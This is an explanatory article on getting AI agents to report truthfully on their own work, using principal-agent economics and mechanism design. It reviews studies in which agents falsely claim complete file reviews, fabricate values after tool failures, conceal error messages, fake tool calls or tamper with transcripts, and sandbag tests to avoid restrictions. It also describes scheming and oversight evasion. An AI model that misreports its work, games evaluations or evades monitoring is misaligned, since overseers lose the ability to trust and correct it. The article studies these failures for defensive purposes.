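# Eliciting private information from automated agents about their actions

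## The principal, the agent and what only the agent knows

Eliciting private information from an automated agent means getting it to report accurately what it did, what it found and how sure it is, when whoever assigned the work was not watching. The agents are mostly language models that use tools to read files, run commands and search the web, and then write up the result. Economists have studied the same difficulty among people since the 1970s, calling it the principal-agent problem, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

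Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to review forty files before a software release, and it reports that there are no serious problems and the code is safe to ship. The report doesn't show her which files the agent opened, whether it read them to the end, or what its tools returned, which may have included an error message or only half a file. She also can't tell whether the agent puts the chance of a missed bug at one percent or thirty, or what else it could have done, such as running the test suite. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on similar review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service, and found that the final response was an unreliable account of the work.

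The principal is the person, firm or system that delegates a task and wants to know what happened, in this case the developer. The agent is the automated system that carries out the task and reports on it. A hidden action is a step that the agent took or skipped and the principal did not observe. Skipping the thirty-first file would be a hidden action. Private information is broader and covers anything in the agent's context (the text available to the model as it works), computation or beliefs that the principal has not observed. The error message and the thirty percent are both examples.

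An agent's type is everything private about it that affects its behaviour. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) divides it into four parts: the actions the agent can carry out, its payoff from each action in each state of the world, its belief about which state holds, and the quality of the evidence it will get before it acts. For the code reviewer, these are whether it can run the tests, whether it favours finding bugs or finishing quickly, how sound it expects the code to be, and how well it can tell a bug from working code by reading.

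A report is anything the agent says or does that informs the principal and on which the agent's later treatment can depend. The written summary is one example. Bergemann and colleagues also count a score on a pre-release test, a request to approve a tool call, the record of a trial period and conduct during training, because people use all of these to decide what a system may do next or how to change it.

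A scheme is incentive compatible if the agent does best by reporting truthfully and, where it also acts, by following the recommendation. Suppose the developer asks how many files the agent can review carefully and assigns that number. The agent could understate its capacity and then skim the smaller set of files it receives. A scheme that deters lying alone and skimming alone may still fail to deter the agent from doing both.

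*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives an example of a scheme that influences an action nobody sees. An employer cannot observe whether a miner works hard. A rich gold find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a rich find from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage the miner shirks, and the employer can expect $1,000. If the employer instead promises $100 for a rich find and nothing otherwise, the miner does better by working hard, and the employer's expected profit rises to about $1,433. The developer has no comparable outcome to base payment on, because clean code and unread code both produce a clean report, so she has to elicit the truth through the report itself.

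### Why a report can be false

The sentence "I reviewed all forty files" can be false for three reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The agent may lack the information. For example, it may have assigned half the files to subagents (other model instances, each with its own context) and have only their reports as evidence that the work is complete. As Smyth and colleagues note, Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 that the model can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them. Rewarding honesty does little in this case because the agent is already passing on what it has. It needs the missing record of the subagents' work.

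The information may also be in the agent's context but never reach the report. For example, the log may show that the agent opened twenty-nine files, while its summary mentions only "the codebase" and nobody asked for a count. Language models also tend to lose information in long contexts, as Rauba and colleagues point out, so the agent can leave a failed read from early in the job out of its report even though the text is still in its context. A more specific question, or a form with one line per file, may be enough to get the information.

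The agent may instead gain by misstating what it did. Smyth and colleagues suggest how training could cause this. As tasks get longer and more tedious, finishing them takes more effort, while claiming to have finished still takes little. A grader who sees only a convincing summary may rate a report that admits a gap below one that claims completeness, and training then penalises disclosure. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims that its o3 model made about its own actions, saying that graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether the same pressure produced the false reports in their own runs. They also offer another possible explanation, in which tasks took so little effort during training that the models always did the work they reported. The models would then never have learned to distinguish doing the work from claiming to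 have done it.

An agent can "gain" from a misreport without planning it. Bergemann and colleagues describe two ways that misreports that look strategic can arise. In one, the model has some grasp of its situation. For example, it can tell that a high test score will bring restrictions, so it underperforms. In the other, the model has no such understanding. Developers retrain or remove systems whose misconduct they detect, so misconduct that escapes detection survives. Over many rounds, this selects for behaviour that is bad only where oversight is weak.

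All of these look alike to the developer. Smyth and colleagues therefore define an overclaim without reference to motive, as a final response that asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. This makes overclaims countable, but a developer can't tell from the count which remedy to try. In runs with subagents, the count may even include honest mistakes. The researchers pool the tool records of the main agent and its helpers, so a main agent that trusted a helper's false claim can be counted as overclaiming.

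### Why a full log does not settle it

The developer could ask for the tool record, which logs the agent's tool calls and what the tools returned. This helps a good deal, because a script can check whether text from the thirty-first file ever reached the agent. Smyth and colleagues measured coverage this way, without relying on a model's judgement.

Reading the whole record can take too long. Rauba and colleagues observe that monitoring stops being practical once checking takes longer than the task itself, and that more complex tasks take more work to verify. When the principal is a language model supervising others, time matters less and the context window matters more. The supervisor cannot hold everything that every subagent read, and processing it all would defeat much of the purpose of delegating.

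The record may also be split across several places. Command-line coding tools store subagents' activity in different ways, and Smyth and colleagues had to collect separate child-session records before they could tell which files a run had covered. A developer who opens the main log alone may find only the instruction to a subagent and the summary it returned.

A log can show that line 20 of a file passed through the agent's context, but it cannot show whether the agent recognised the flaw on that line or what probability it would give to having missed a flaw. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Rauba and colleagues cite evidence that such reasoning does not faithfully reflect what produced the answer. Logs also mostly omit the actions the agent could have taken and didn't.

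The record is also not always genuine. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Smyth and colleagues, METR found that agents expecting a scorer to inspect their transcripts tried out ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had clearly faked.

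Rauba and colleagues argue that two conditions together produce agency loss, a gap between the outcome the principal wanted and the one it gets. The first is that agents receive task-specific information that does not automatically reach the principal. To be fully informed, the principal would need to obtain and process every intermediate step of every agent. Because this takes so much work, some relevant information stays with the agents. The second condition is that the agents' goals can diverge from the principal's.

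On this basis they propose to describe "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals, in older economic terms. A system that secretly works against its principal now is a case of moral hazard, the economists' term for problems caused by hidden action. One that feigns good intentions to win trust or deployment, and means to use them later, is a case of adverse selection, where the problem comes from a hidden type. The new labels matter because economists have remedies for both, such as pay that depends on outcomes, or screening that gets different types to reveal themselves.

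The claim about information is the stronger of the two. However, while full observation takes a lot of work, a particular check can take very little, as the file-coverage script shows. The claim about goals relies heavily on staged experiments, in which researchers confronted models with a conflict of goals or a threat of replacement. The remedies are still at the research stage. Rauba and colleagues end with questions about how to design such schemes for language models and do not test one.

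### Whether the agent has incentives at all

The miner's bonus worked because the miner wanted money. It is disputed whether a language model wants anything in a sense that an incentive scheme could use.

Bengt Holmström set out the standard model of hidden action in 1979. The principal chooses a payment schedule s, which pays the agent s(Y) when the observable outcome is Y, and the effort e that it hopes to get. The agent's expected payoff is E[u(s(Y)) | e] − c(e), where u is its utility from the payment and c is its cost of effort. The principal's choice must satisfy two constraints: the agent's expected payoff must be at least as good as what it could get elsewhere, and e must be the effort level that maximizes that payoff.

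*Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) drops both constraints for the AI system and keeps them for the humans around it. In the paper's model, the system is an executor that has no utility of its own and does not choose whether to take part or how hard to work. It receives a specification with an objective and a set of permitted alternatives, and picks the alternative that scores highest given its input. Picking any other alternative is an execution error, which testing can find.

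The difficulty then is getting what people know into the system, whereas the classical problem was getting knowledge out of the agent. In their setting, a wealth manager instructs the system on behalf of a client, and the system needs what both of them know. They prove that if two clients' circumstances produce the same input but call for portfolios with no overlap, no rule that works from that input can guarantee the best portfolio in both cases. This holds regardless of the system's objectives.

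Kurz and colleagues offer the executor as a modelling assumption, not as a finding about language models. Lawyers have held the view for longer. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes Anthony Bellia's 2001 statement that a bot is not a utility maximiser, and Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's remark that "robots don't necessarily care about money". Kolt finds limited but growing evidence that current AI agents pursue self-interest, and thinks that they often cause harm through incompetence where a human agent would cause it through disloyalty. He also cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's point that programming an AI to care about its own resources would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve.

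Bergemann and colleagues take the other side and offer two readings of an AI system's "preferences". On the literal reading, preferences are rewards, or whatever training on rewards has produced in the model, and the model is optimising for something even if nobody can say what. The second reading claims less and follows the economic tradition of revealed preference. If a system's choices are coherent and stable, an analyst can represent them as if they maximised some utility function. "Preference" is then shorthand for a pattern of behaviour and implies nothing about an inner life.

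Rauba and colleagues argue that utility maximisation often suits language models better than it suits people, since developers explicitly train them to optimise objectives. But a model trained on one objective may have learned a different one. Hadfield and Koh's central caution in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) is that AI agents are optimisers, but nobody can be sure what they optimise. Several experiments they review find choices consistent with expected utility maximisation, while other work disputes that the models have stable and steerable preferences, and few studies had examined whether their beliefs are stable or well calibrated. If a model's preferences change with the wording of a prompt, a reward designed for its preferences under one wording will not suit those under another.

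Any claim that an agent will tell the truth because it does better that way needs at least the thin version of the view that Bergemann and colleagues take. In that version, behaviour responds in some regular way to what follows a report, whether through foresight during the task or through training that kept the reports that scored well. The revelation principle (a theorem about which outcomes any scheme can bring about), rewards for accurate probabilities, reputation, peer scoring and the deterrent effect of an audit all depend on such a response. They don't apply to a pure executor, which would not lie for gain or tell the truth for a reward. Other tools work on either view, such as comparing a report with the tool record, auditing to find errors, measuring how well stated confidence matches results, restricting permissions and writing a clearer instruction.

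Even if automated agents respond to incentives, the economists' theorems rest on other assumptions. The essay *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, co-written by Tom Davidson, lists several: agents work because someone pays them, institutions can enforce the contract, and the principal knows every action open to the agent. The essay treats payment as a minor problem, since computing power or some other resource could replace a wage. Knowing every possible action is harder. The last thing the developer didn't know was what her agent could have done, and most of the classical models assume that she knows this. Bergemann and colleagues partly relax this assumption with a designer who doesn't know which actions a given agent can carry out, but has a complete list of the actions that any agent might be able to.

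### The duty to inform

The law requires human agents to inform their principals. Kolt sets out the rule from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the common law. An agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that it knows or should know, when it knows that the principal would want them or that they are material to its duties. It must also disclose its own breaches and be honest throughout, and it bears the burden of showing that it disclosed enough. A human reviewer who had skipped eleven of the forty files would have to tell the developer, even if the developer didn't ask.

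Kolt thinks it reasonable to require the same of AI agents, but it is unclear how anyone would determine what such an agent "knows", let alone what it "should know". He calls it an open scientific question whether models accurately communicate whatever knowledge they retain. It is also unclear whether subagents should disclose only to the agent that appointed them or also to the human principal, who is likely to know far less about them than that agent does.

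For one narrow class of facts, a third party can use the overclaim criterion of Smyth and colleagues to check what had appeared in the agent's context instead of what the agent knew. Such a test could support a duty to disclose unread files, but not a duty to disclose doubt, because no log entry records how likely the agent thought it was that it had missed something.

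## What agents say about their tool use, checked against the record

An agent's claim to have read a file is among the easiest to check. Smyth and colleagues checked such claims in 1,140 reviews for OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks published in September 2026. Other researchers have studied what agents report when a tool fails, returns a wrong answer, or never runs.

### Incomplete reviews

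All five tasks in OverclaimBench are feasible. Three involve code: a security brief on a billing service (100 files), a security brief on an infrastructure configuration (100 files), and a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files). The other two involve text. In one, the agent vets 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off. In the other, it turns 519 documents from a software team's backlog into a plan for the team's next sprint, a short fixed period of work.

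Earlier studies mostly tested whether an agent would admit failure when a tool was broken or an input was withheld. In this study the tools worked, and each set of files fit in the context window of every proprietary model. The prompts asked the agent how it had scoped its review and gave it no reason to hide anything. Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task twenty times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks.

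A file counted as touched if at least one line found in no other file of the task appeared in a tool result, whether the agent opened the file, searched it or left it to a subagent. Seeing the filename in a directory listing did not count. Even by this lenient test, agents touched every file in only 366 runs (32.1%). They read every line unique to one file in 19.3% of runs.

Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judge, then compared the final responses from the other 774 runs with the lists of untouched files. It judged that the agent admitted the gap in 152 runs (13.3% of the total), didn't mention it in 213 (18.7%) and falsely claimed a complete review in 409 (35.9%). Smyth and colleagues call a review misleading if it omits the gap or overclaims, and 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. The table gives percentages of each model's runs, except in the last column, which gives the percentage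 of its incomplete reviews that were misleading.

| Model | All files touched | Gap admitted | Gap omitted | Overclaim | Misleading, among incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2 |
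| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (text tasks only) | 0 | 15 | 30 | 55 | 85.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5 |

In the most extreme published example, Claude Sonnet 5 accessed one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. On the same task, Claude Opus 5 read 74 proofs line by line, reported that number, and named 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap in its review. An omission can be harder to spot than a false claim. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but compiling a file does not add its text to the model's context, and the text of 85 files was never added.

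Whether an omission misleads depends partly on what the reader expects. A brief on a service's main risks does not obviously require reading every file, and a developer might expect a targeted search. An explicit claim to have read everything cannot be defended that way. The judge was consistent when the researchers had it repeat each verdict eight times. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of the incomplete runs, and most disagreements were over whether a review omitted the gap or overclaimed. Repetition would not reveal a bias that all eight verdicts shared.

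The models differ in how they mislead as well as how often. Grok-4.6 rarely overclaimed, but about two thirds of its incomplete reviews didn't mention the unread files. In its incomplete reviews, Opus 5 always either admitted that it had left files unread or claimed to have read everything. Grok-4.6 ranks as the most honest of the twelve models by overclaims alone, but in the middle by all misleading reviews. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no less likely to mislead once they had left files unread.

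These percentages do not predict how often agents overclaim in ordinary work. The researchers designed the tasks to require thorough reading, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. There were also only five tasks, and the rates varied strongly between them. The runs do show that agents sometimes overclaim when their tools work, the job is feasible and nobody has asked them to lie.

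### Delegating the reading

If agents stop early because reading hundreds of files is tedious, splitting the job among subagents should help. Smyth and colleagues tested this in another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the other half. Requiring them raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of lines read from 67.0% to 87.3%. Overclaims fell from 34.5% to 16.3% of all runs.

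With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. Among the incomplete reviews, however, the share that were misleading, meaning they did not say they were incomplete, rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The researchers conclude that subagents do not improve honesty. But a developer who receives a single review should also care about the overall rate of misleading reviews, which fell from 46% of all runs (276) to about 31% (183).

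Without subagents, every misleading review from the Claude models was an overclaim. Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 also left gaps unmentioned when they had subagents. The pooled tool records can't show whether the main agent knew of these gaps or had trusted a subagent that skipped a file.

### What the unread files contained

The researchers planted between one and four defects in each task, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers or a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of defects (720 of 1,237), about 1.8 times the rate for agents that touched every file (32.4%, or 342 of 1,055). This ratio applies to individual defects, although the paper's discussion presents it as comparing the chances that a run misses at least one.

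Unread text explains most of the missed defects. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had entered their context, and 1.8% of the time when any of it was missing. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%), partly because many of those runs came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to see. So an admission does not indicate a better review, but a developer who sees one knows she needs to look again.

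A model that read the right text could still report on it inaccurately. In a separate check, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof, and reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The researchers suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the proof as written, but they present this only as an interpretation.

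### Tool failures with and without an error message

The agents in OverclaimBench could have got the information by reading on, but *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had no way to get the information they needed. Its 1,024 questions covered 16 fictional internal systems, including a bank, an airline and a medical records service. Each question asked for an exact value, such as an account balance, that only a tool could supply. The software forced the model to call the tool, which always returned something unusable.

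The failures were divided equally among eight types. Two types, server errors and timeouts, were signalled, meaning that the result carried an error status. The other six carried the status "ok", but the value was redacted, corrupted, out of date, missing, cut off or absent because the result had the wrong structure. A response counted as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning or declined for a false reason, such as claiming to have no access to account balances when the tool was designed to look them up.

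The main model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a short prompt telling it to base its answer on the value that the tool returned. Sethi and colleagues calculated their rates from the 688 questions that fell within the tools' stated purpose, because elsewhere a refusal such as "I can't look that up" could be true. The model was dishonest in 14.10% of these cases. The rate depended almost entirely on the error status:

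| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses (%) |
|---|---|
| Server error (signalled) | 0.0 |
| Timeout (signalled) | 0.0 |
| Result cut off | 3.5 |
| Empty result | 8.1 |
| Wrong structure | 14.0 |
| Out-of-date value | 18.6 |
| Corrupted value | 23.3 |
| Redacted value | 45.3 |

The 14.10% is therefore an average over a mixture that the researchers chose. The rate would be close to zero where tools mostly time out, and could be several times higher where they often return redacted fields. The definition is also broad enough that a reply giving the balance as "[REDACTED]" counts the same as one that invents a sum, although few customers would mistake the placeholder for an amount.

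The model was still dishonest in 10.17% of cases without the instruction to rely on the tool, so that instruction does not fully explain the dishonesty. Only one of 5,111 responses gave a value with a warning that it might be unreliable. Sethi and colleagues also examined the prompts that nine widely used agent frameworks supply and found no instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

To fix this, the researchers added a status field. Before answering, the model had to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" on its own line, choosing FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. Dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, with 92 answers improving and one getting worse. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a way to declare failure, left the rate at 6.54%. Replacing the instruction to rely on the tool with one to verify its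 output left the rate at 4.51%.

Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named state that it can report instead of an answer. A confession also gives the model a place to report its failures, in a separate output. But their instruction also listed errors, empty results, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape as reasons to write FAILED. That list covers six of the eight failure types in the test, so some of the improvement may have come from it. And because every result in the benchmark was unusable, the experiment couldn't measure how often the status field would lead a model to reject a good one.

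There is less evidence from other models. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b with the neutral prompt, the prompt to rely on the tool, and a prompt to verify its output. All three fabricated 6 to 17 percentage points more often when told to rely on the tool. The instruction to verify reduced fabrication in all three, significantly in two. None of them was tested with the status field, so the fall to 0.87% was shown only for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even with that model, the effect was smaller under the frameworks' own prompts: the dishonest rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI, from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex, and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents.

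A status line is still useful to a principal because a simple text search can find it. When the line read FAILED, the judge rated the response honest more than 99% of the time. When the model left the line out, it fabricated in nearly half of cases, so a missing line is a reason to check. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same family as the main model, and one person checked its labels on a sample of 30 responses.

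### Error messages that agents leave out

In other tests, agents have concealed failures even when a tool returned an error message. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks that the models could not complete as asked. In one group, the answer was in an attached file, but the tools for reading files returned simulated errors. The share of cases in which a model gave an answer without mentioning the failure ranged from 27.5% (GPT-4.1) to 97.5% (Kimi-k2). The rates were higher still when the file opened normally but did not contain the answer.

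The agents also concealed that material was missing by finding or making a substitute. In some tasks the requested file was unreadable, but a file with a similar name sat in the same folder. GLM-4.5 used the substitute and concealed this in 90% of cases. In other tasks the agent had to download a document but had no tool for doing so. Some agents wrote a file themselves, saved it under the requested name and reported a successful download. Guo and colleagues counted a made-up file as honest if the agent said or even hinted that it was synthetic.

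Guo and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the zero rate for signalled failures in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. The two studies used different models and also gave them different opportunities to guess. Nobody can plausibly guess the balance of a fictional account, but Guo and colleagues' questions sometimes required a fixed format, such as multiple choice, which allows a guess and leaves little room to mention a problem. They found that strict formats and jobs with several steps made concealment much more common. An error message may be enough to get an honest report only when the agent can't produce something that looks like an answer, though neither study tested this directly.

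*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that when a task has no valid solution, any reported success is evidence of a shortcut, so a checker does not need to reconstruct what the agent did. The drawback is that the agent faces an unusual choice between admitting failure and inventing a result, whereas the agents in OverclaimBench could also finish the task.

### Doubts that do not reach the user

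A tool can also return a plausible but wrong answer. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with web search, a subagent that summarised documents, and a code executor that did arithmetic. They let each tool produce a result, then changed only the part that mattered. For instance, they made search results name a former German chancellor as the current one. In the arithmetic task, they changed the size of the number by up to a factor of two and sometimes reversed its sign.

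On average, models carried the wrong content into their final answers in 68.0% of cases with search, 40.1% with the subagent and 35.5% with the code executor. A model that searches for something it doesn't know isn't making a false report just by repeating the result, so Yang and colleagues looked separately at questions that a model answered correctly without any tool. On those questions, wrong results still displaced the right answer in 56.4% of cases with search, 26.8% with the subagent and 33.5% with the code executor.

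Across search and arithmetic, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted wrong content warned the user that something was wrong. Without Meta's Muse Glimmer, which gave a warning in about half of its search cases, the figure was 1.5%.

In many runs, the model's reasoning contained doubts. Full reasoning is available for the two Qwen models. In the arithmetic runs where they gave the user a wrong result they had adopted, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of cases and included the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 62.8% of the available reasoning summaries from search mentioned a conflict, and none of the corresponding answers contained a warning.

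The two GPT models mentioned a conflict far less often, in 4.1% to 14.6% of cases. OpenAI and Google release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so a low figure could mean that the model had no doubts or that the summary omitted them. A principal who wants to check an agent's reports against its reasoning has to know whether she is reading the full reasoning or a summary.

Two further experiments suggest that the models had more information than they passed on. In the first, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three open-weight models just after they received a result from the code executor. It distinguished correct from corrupted results almost perfectly, although a classifier can detect a difference that the model doesn't use. In the second, they gave six models the same wrong arithmetic as information from the user instead of as a tool result,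 and adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. The models' access to tools and the structure of the exchange also changed, so the source of the information may not explain the whole drop. Still, the models could evidently reject those numbers in some circumstances.

Telling models to verify conflicting results with further tool use lowered adoption from 40.2% to 30.4% for arithmetic and from 75.4% to 70.0% for search. It had little effect on accuracy when the tool was right. Marking search results as low-reliability lowered adoption to 70.3%. A principal could also have a second model check tool outputs before the agent relies on them.

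### Reports of tools that never ran

The software that passes a model's requests to tools and returns the results, often called the harness, can cause a false report that looks like the model's own invention. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, examined 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tasks. In one test condition, the agent reported a tool result in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, although no tool had produced any output.

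The harness was designed for the model to write an action, wait for the result, and then write a final answer. However, it did not stop the model after the action, and it gave priority to any final answer. If a model wrote both at once, the run ended with that answer before the tool could start. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model executed no tool call. Qwen2.5-14B executed tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% when it used its built-in tool-calling format.

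The tool did not run because of the harness, but the model still wrote down a temperature or an appointment before it could have known one. A better harness would have stopped the model in time or replaced the guess with a real result, so Gurram treats the rates as properties of a model in a particular harness. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also old by now. In a small pilot with four OpenAI models, fabrication was about as common with real tools (11.6%) as with simulated ones (13.8%), so the simulation probably did not cause the fabrication.

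Graders who saw only the answer, not the tool record, often missed invented results. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when graded by matching words from a reference text, because its invented answers named the right city or event. It scored 5.6% when a program checked its calls and reported values against the tool record. People working from the same reference texts did little better than word matching. Three annotators all agreed on 91 of 100 runs, but their majority verdict differed from the program's on 18 of the 85 runs the program could check. The values the tools should have returned supported the program in 16 of those 18 runs and the annotators in none. In eight of the 18, the agent described a plausible result without running any tool.

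A harness can also change a request without telling the agent. Gurram did this deliberately, replacing one detail of the first tool call after the model had written it, so that a question about London became one about Manchester. The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5% across 1,085 matched pairs of runs. In 157 of the pairs, a correct answer became wrong because the agent never repeated the call with the right detail, and in 152 of these its original request had been correct. The principal needs a log of both the request and the executed call to tell who was at fault, because the request alone would not reveal the change and the executed call alone would make the mistake look like the agent's.

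### Reports in everyday use

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 software projects. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done, and kept the 16,118 that the conversation supported. Agents had misreported the status of their own work in 22.58% of these episodes, or about 3,600. The share was 20.36% in code editors and 26.66% in command-line tools.

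This figure is a share of complaints, so a developer can't use it to estimate how often an agent's report is false. The data include an episode only if somebody noticed the problem and objected in the conversation, so they omit false reports that nobody caught or that the developer corrected without comment. Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate reports made up a growing share of episodes while episodes overall became rarer. The share could grow without any rise in the number of false reports if agents improved faster at other things.

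AI developers now look for the problem themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores false completion claims in the system cards (safety reports that accompany a release) for its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

After o3 made false claims about its actions, OpenAI tried to train the behaviour away by giving models impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, which came later, still falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs in OverclaimBench, and were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. The training therefore did not solve the problem for long reviews that an agent could have finished. These figures don't show whether it helped, because there is no version of the models without the training to compare against.

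### Which cause produced which report

An agent may give a false report because it lacks the information, because the information never reaches the report, or because it gains by misstating it. Gurram's altered requests are the clearest case of missing information, since the agent could have detected the change only from an odd-looking result. The agent probably also lacked information in some delegated reviews, where a helper skipped a file and did not say so.

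The Qwen models' arithmetic is the best evidence that models had information they did not report. The correct value was often in a model's reasoning but not in its answer. The status field also fits this explanation, because it nearly eliminated dishonest answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash without offering a reward or supplying new facts about the result. But an unflagged failure is a borderline case, because the placeholder or empty field was in the model's context but the model had to infer that the call had failed. By listing what counts as a failure, the instruction may have helped the model to recognise one as well as to report it.

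The most direct evidence that agents misreport their actions for gain comes from *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark that pressures agents to report progress. In one coding task, the prompt warned that honestly reporting unmodified code would bring an immediate penalty in the evaluation. In a security task, the agent correctly identified that it had not completed a required check, but its conclusion contradicted this. Gain is not the only possible explanation, though, because the security prompt urged the agent to report success, and an agent that merely followed instructions would have produced the same report.

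The 409 overclaims in OverclaimBench can't be sorted this way. An agent that read 175 of 221 files and claimed to have read them all may have lost count over a long job. That explanation is much less plausible for an agent that looked at only one of 240 proofs, but even there nothing shows that training had rewarded such claims. Smyth and colleagues asked no follow-up questions after a run, to avoid making the agents suspect a test, so we don't know whether a file-by-file form would have gotten accurate answers.

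The causes are no easier to tell apart in real sessions. In a study by Tang and colleagues, two experts labelled the causes of 100 episodes using a broader set of categories, and they chose the same labels only 65% of the time. To separate the causes, an experimenter would have to keep the task fixed and change one thing at a time: whether the agent sees its own tool record, how specific the question is, or what the agent gains from its answer.

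## A general model of truthful reports and obedient actions

When an agent misreports because it gains by doing so, a more specific question or a fuller log may not be enough. The principal also has to change the consequences of the report. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested parties to a chosen outcome, can show how much this can achieve. In a September 2026 paper that they call preliminary, Bergemann and colleagues apply mechanism design to AI systems whose aims and abilities the principal doesn't know. The paper is theoretical and contains no experiments.

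### The order of events

The model has one principal, one agent and an uncertain state of the world, θ, such as whether the code under review contains a serious flaw. Events follow in this order:

1. The agent learns its type t, whose four parts are written A[t] (feasible actions), u[t] (payoffs), h[t] (belief about the state) and π[t] (quality of evidence).
2. The agent sends a report t̂, which is a claim to be a particular type.
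3. The principal answers with a recommendation, a plan that names an action for every signal the agent might receive.
4. The agent receives a private signal s, which depends on the state and on its true type.
5. The agent chooses any action a′ that it can carry out, whether or not the plan recommends it.
6. The agent gets u[t](a′, θ) + r(t̂, a′, θ), its own payoff plus a reward. The principal gets v(a′, θ).

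The principal fixes in advance a reward rule r, which may depend on the report, the action and the state. A reward of minus infinity represents a ban, so permissions are a special case in which every reward is either zero or minus infinity.

For the code reviewer, the report might be its score on a trial review, and the plan might be to approve a file that looks sound and send any other file to the developer. The signal is the agent's assessment of the code after reading it. The developer never sees this assessment.

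In the model, the report comes before the work, so it more naturally represents a test score or a claim about ability than a summary written afterwards. The model can still cover a summary, because an "action" may be a sequence of steps that ends with writing one. A more serious restriction is that rewards can depend only on what the principal can measure. If the tool record shows which files the agent opened but doesn't distinguish careful reading from skimming, the developer can reward the agent for opening the files but not for reading them carefully.

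The idea of an agent that both reports and acts comes from the economist Roger Myerson, who in 1982 analysed principals dealing with people who have private information and make private choices. In this setting, an incentive-compatible scheme has to get people both to report honestly and to follow the principal's recommendations.

### Ability can be concealed but not counterfeited

In the simplest models of this kind, any type can claim to be any other. In 1986, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied models in which a principal can partly verify an agent's information, so the claims an agent can make depend on its type. Bergemann and colleagues apply this idea to tests of AI systems. They write t ⊵ t̂ when type t can pass every test that type t̂ can pass, so t can claim to be t̂.

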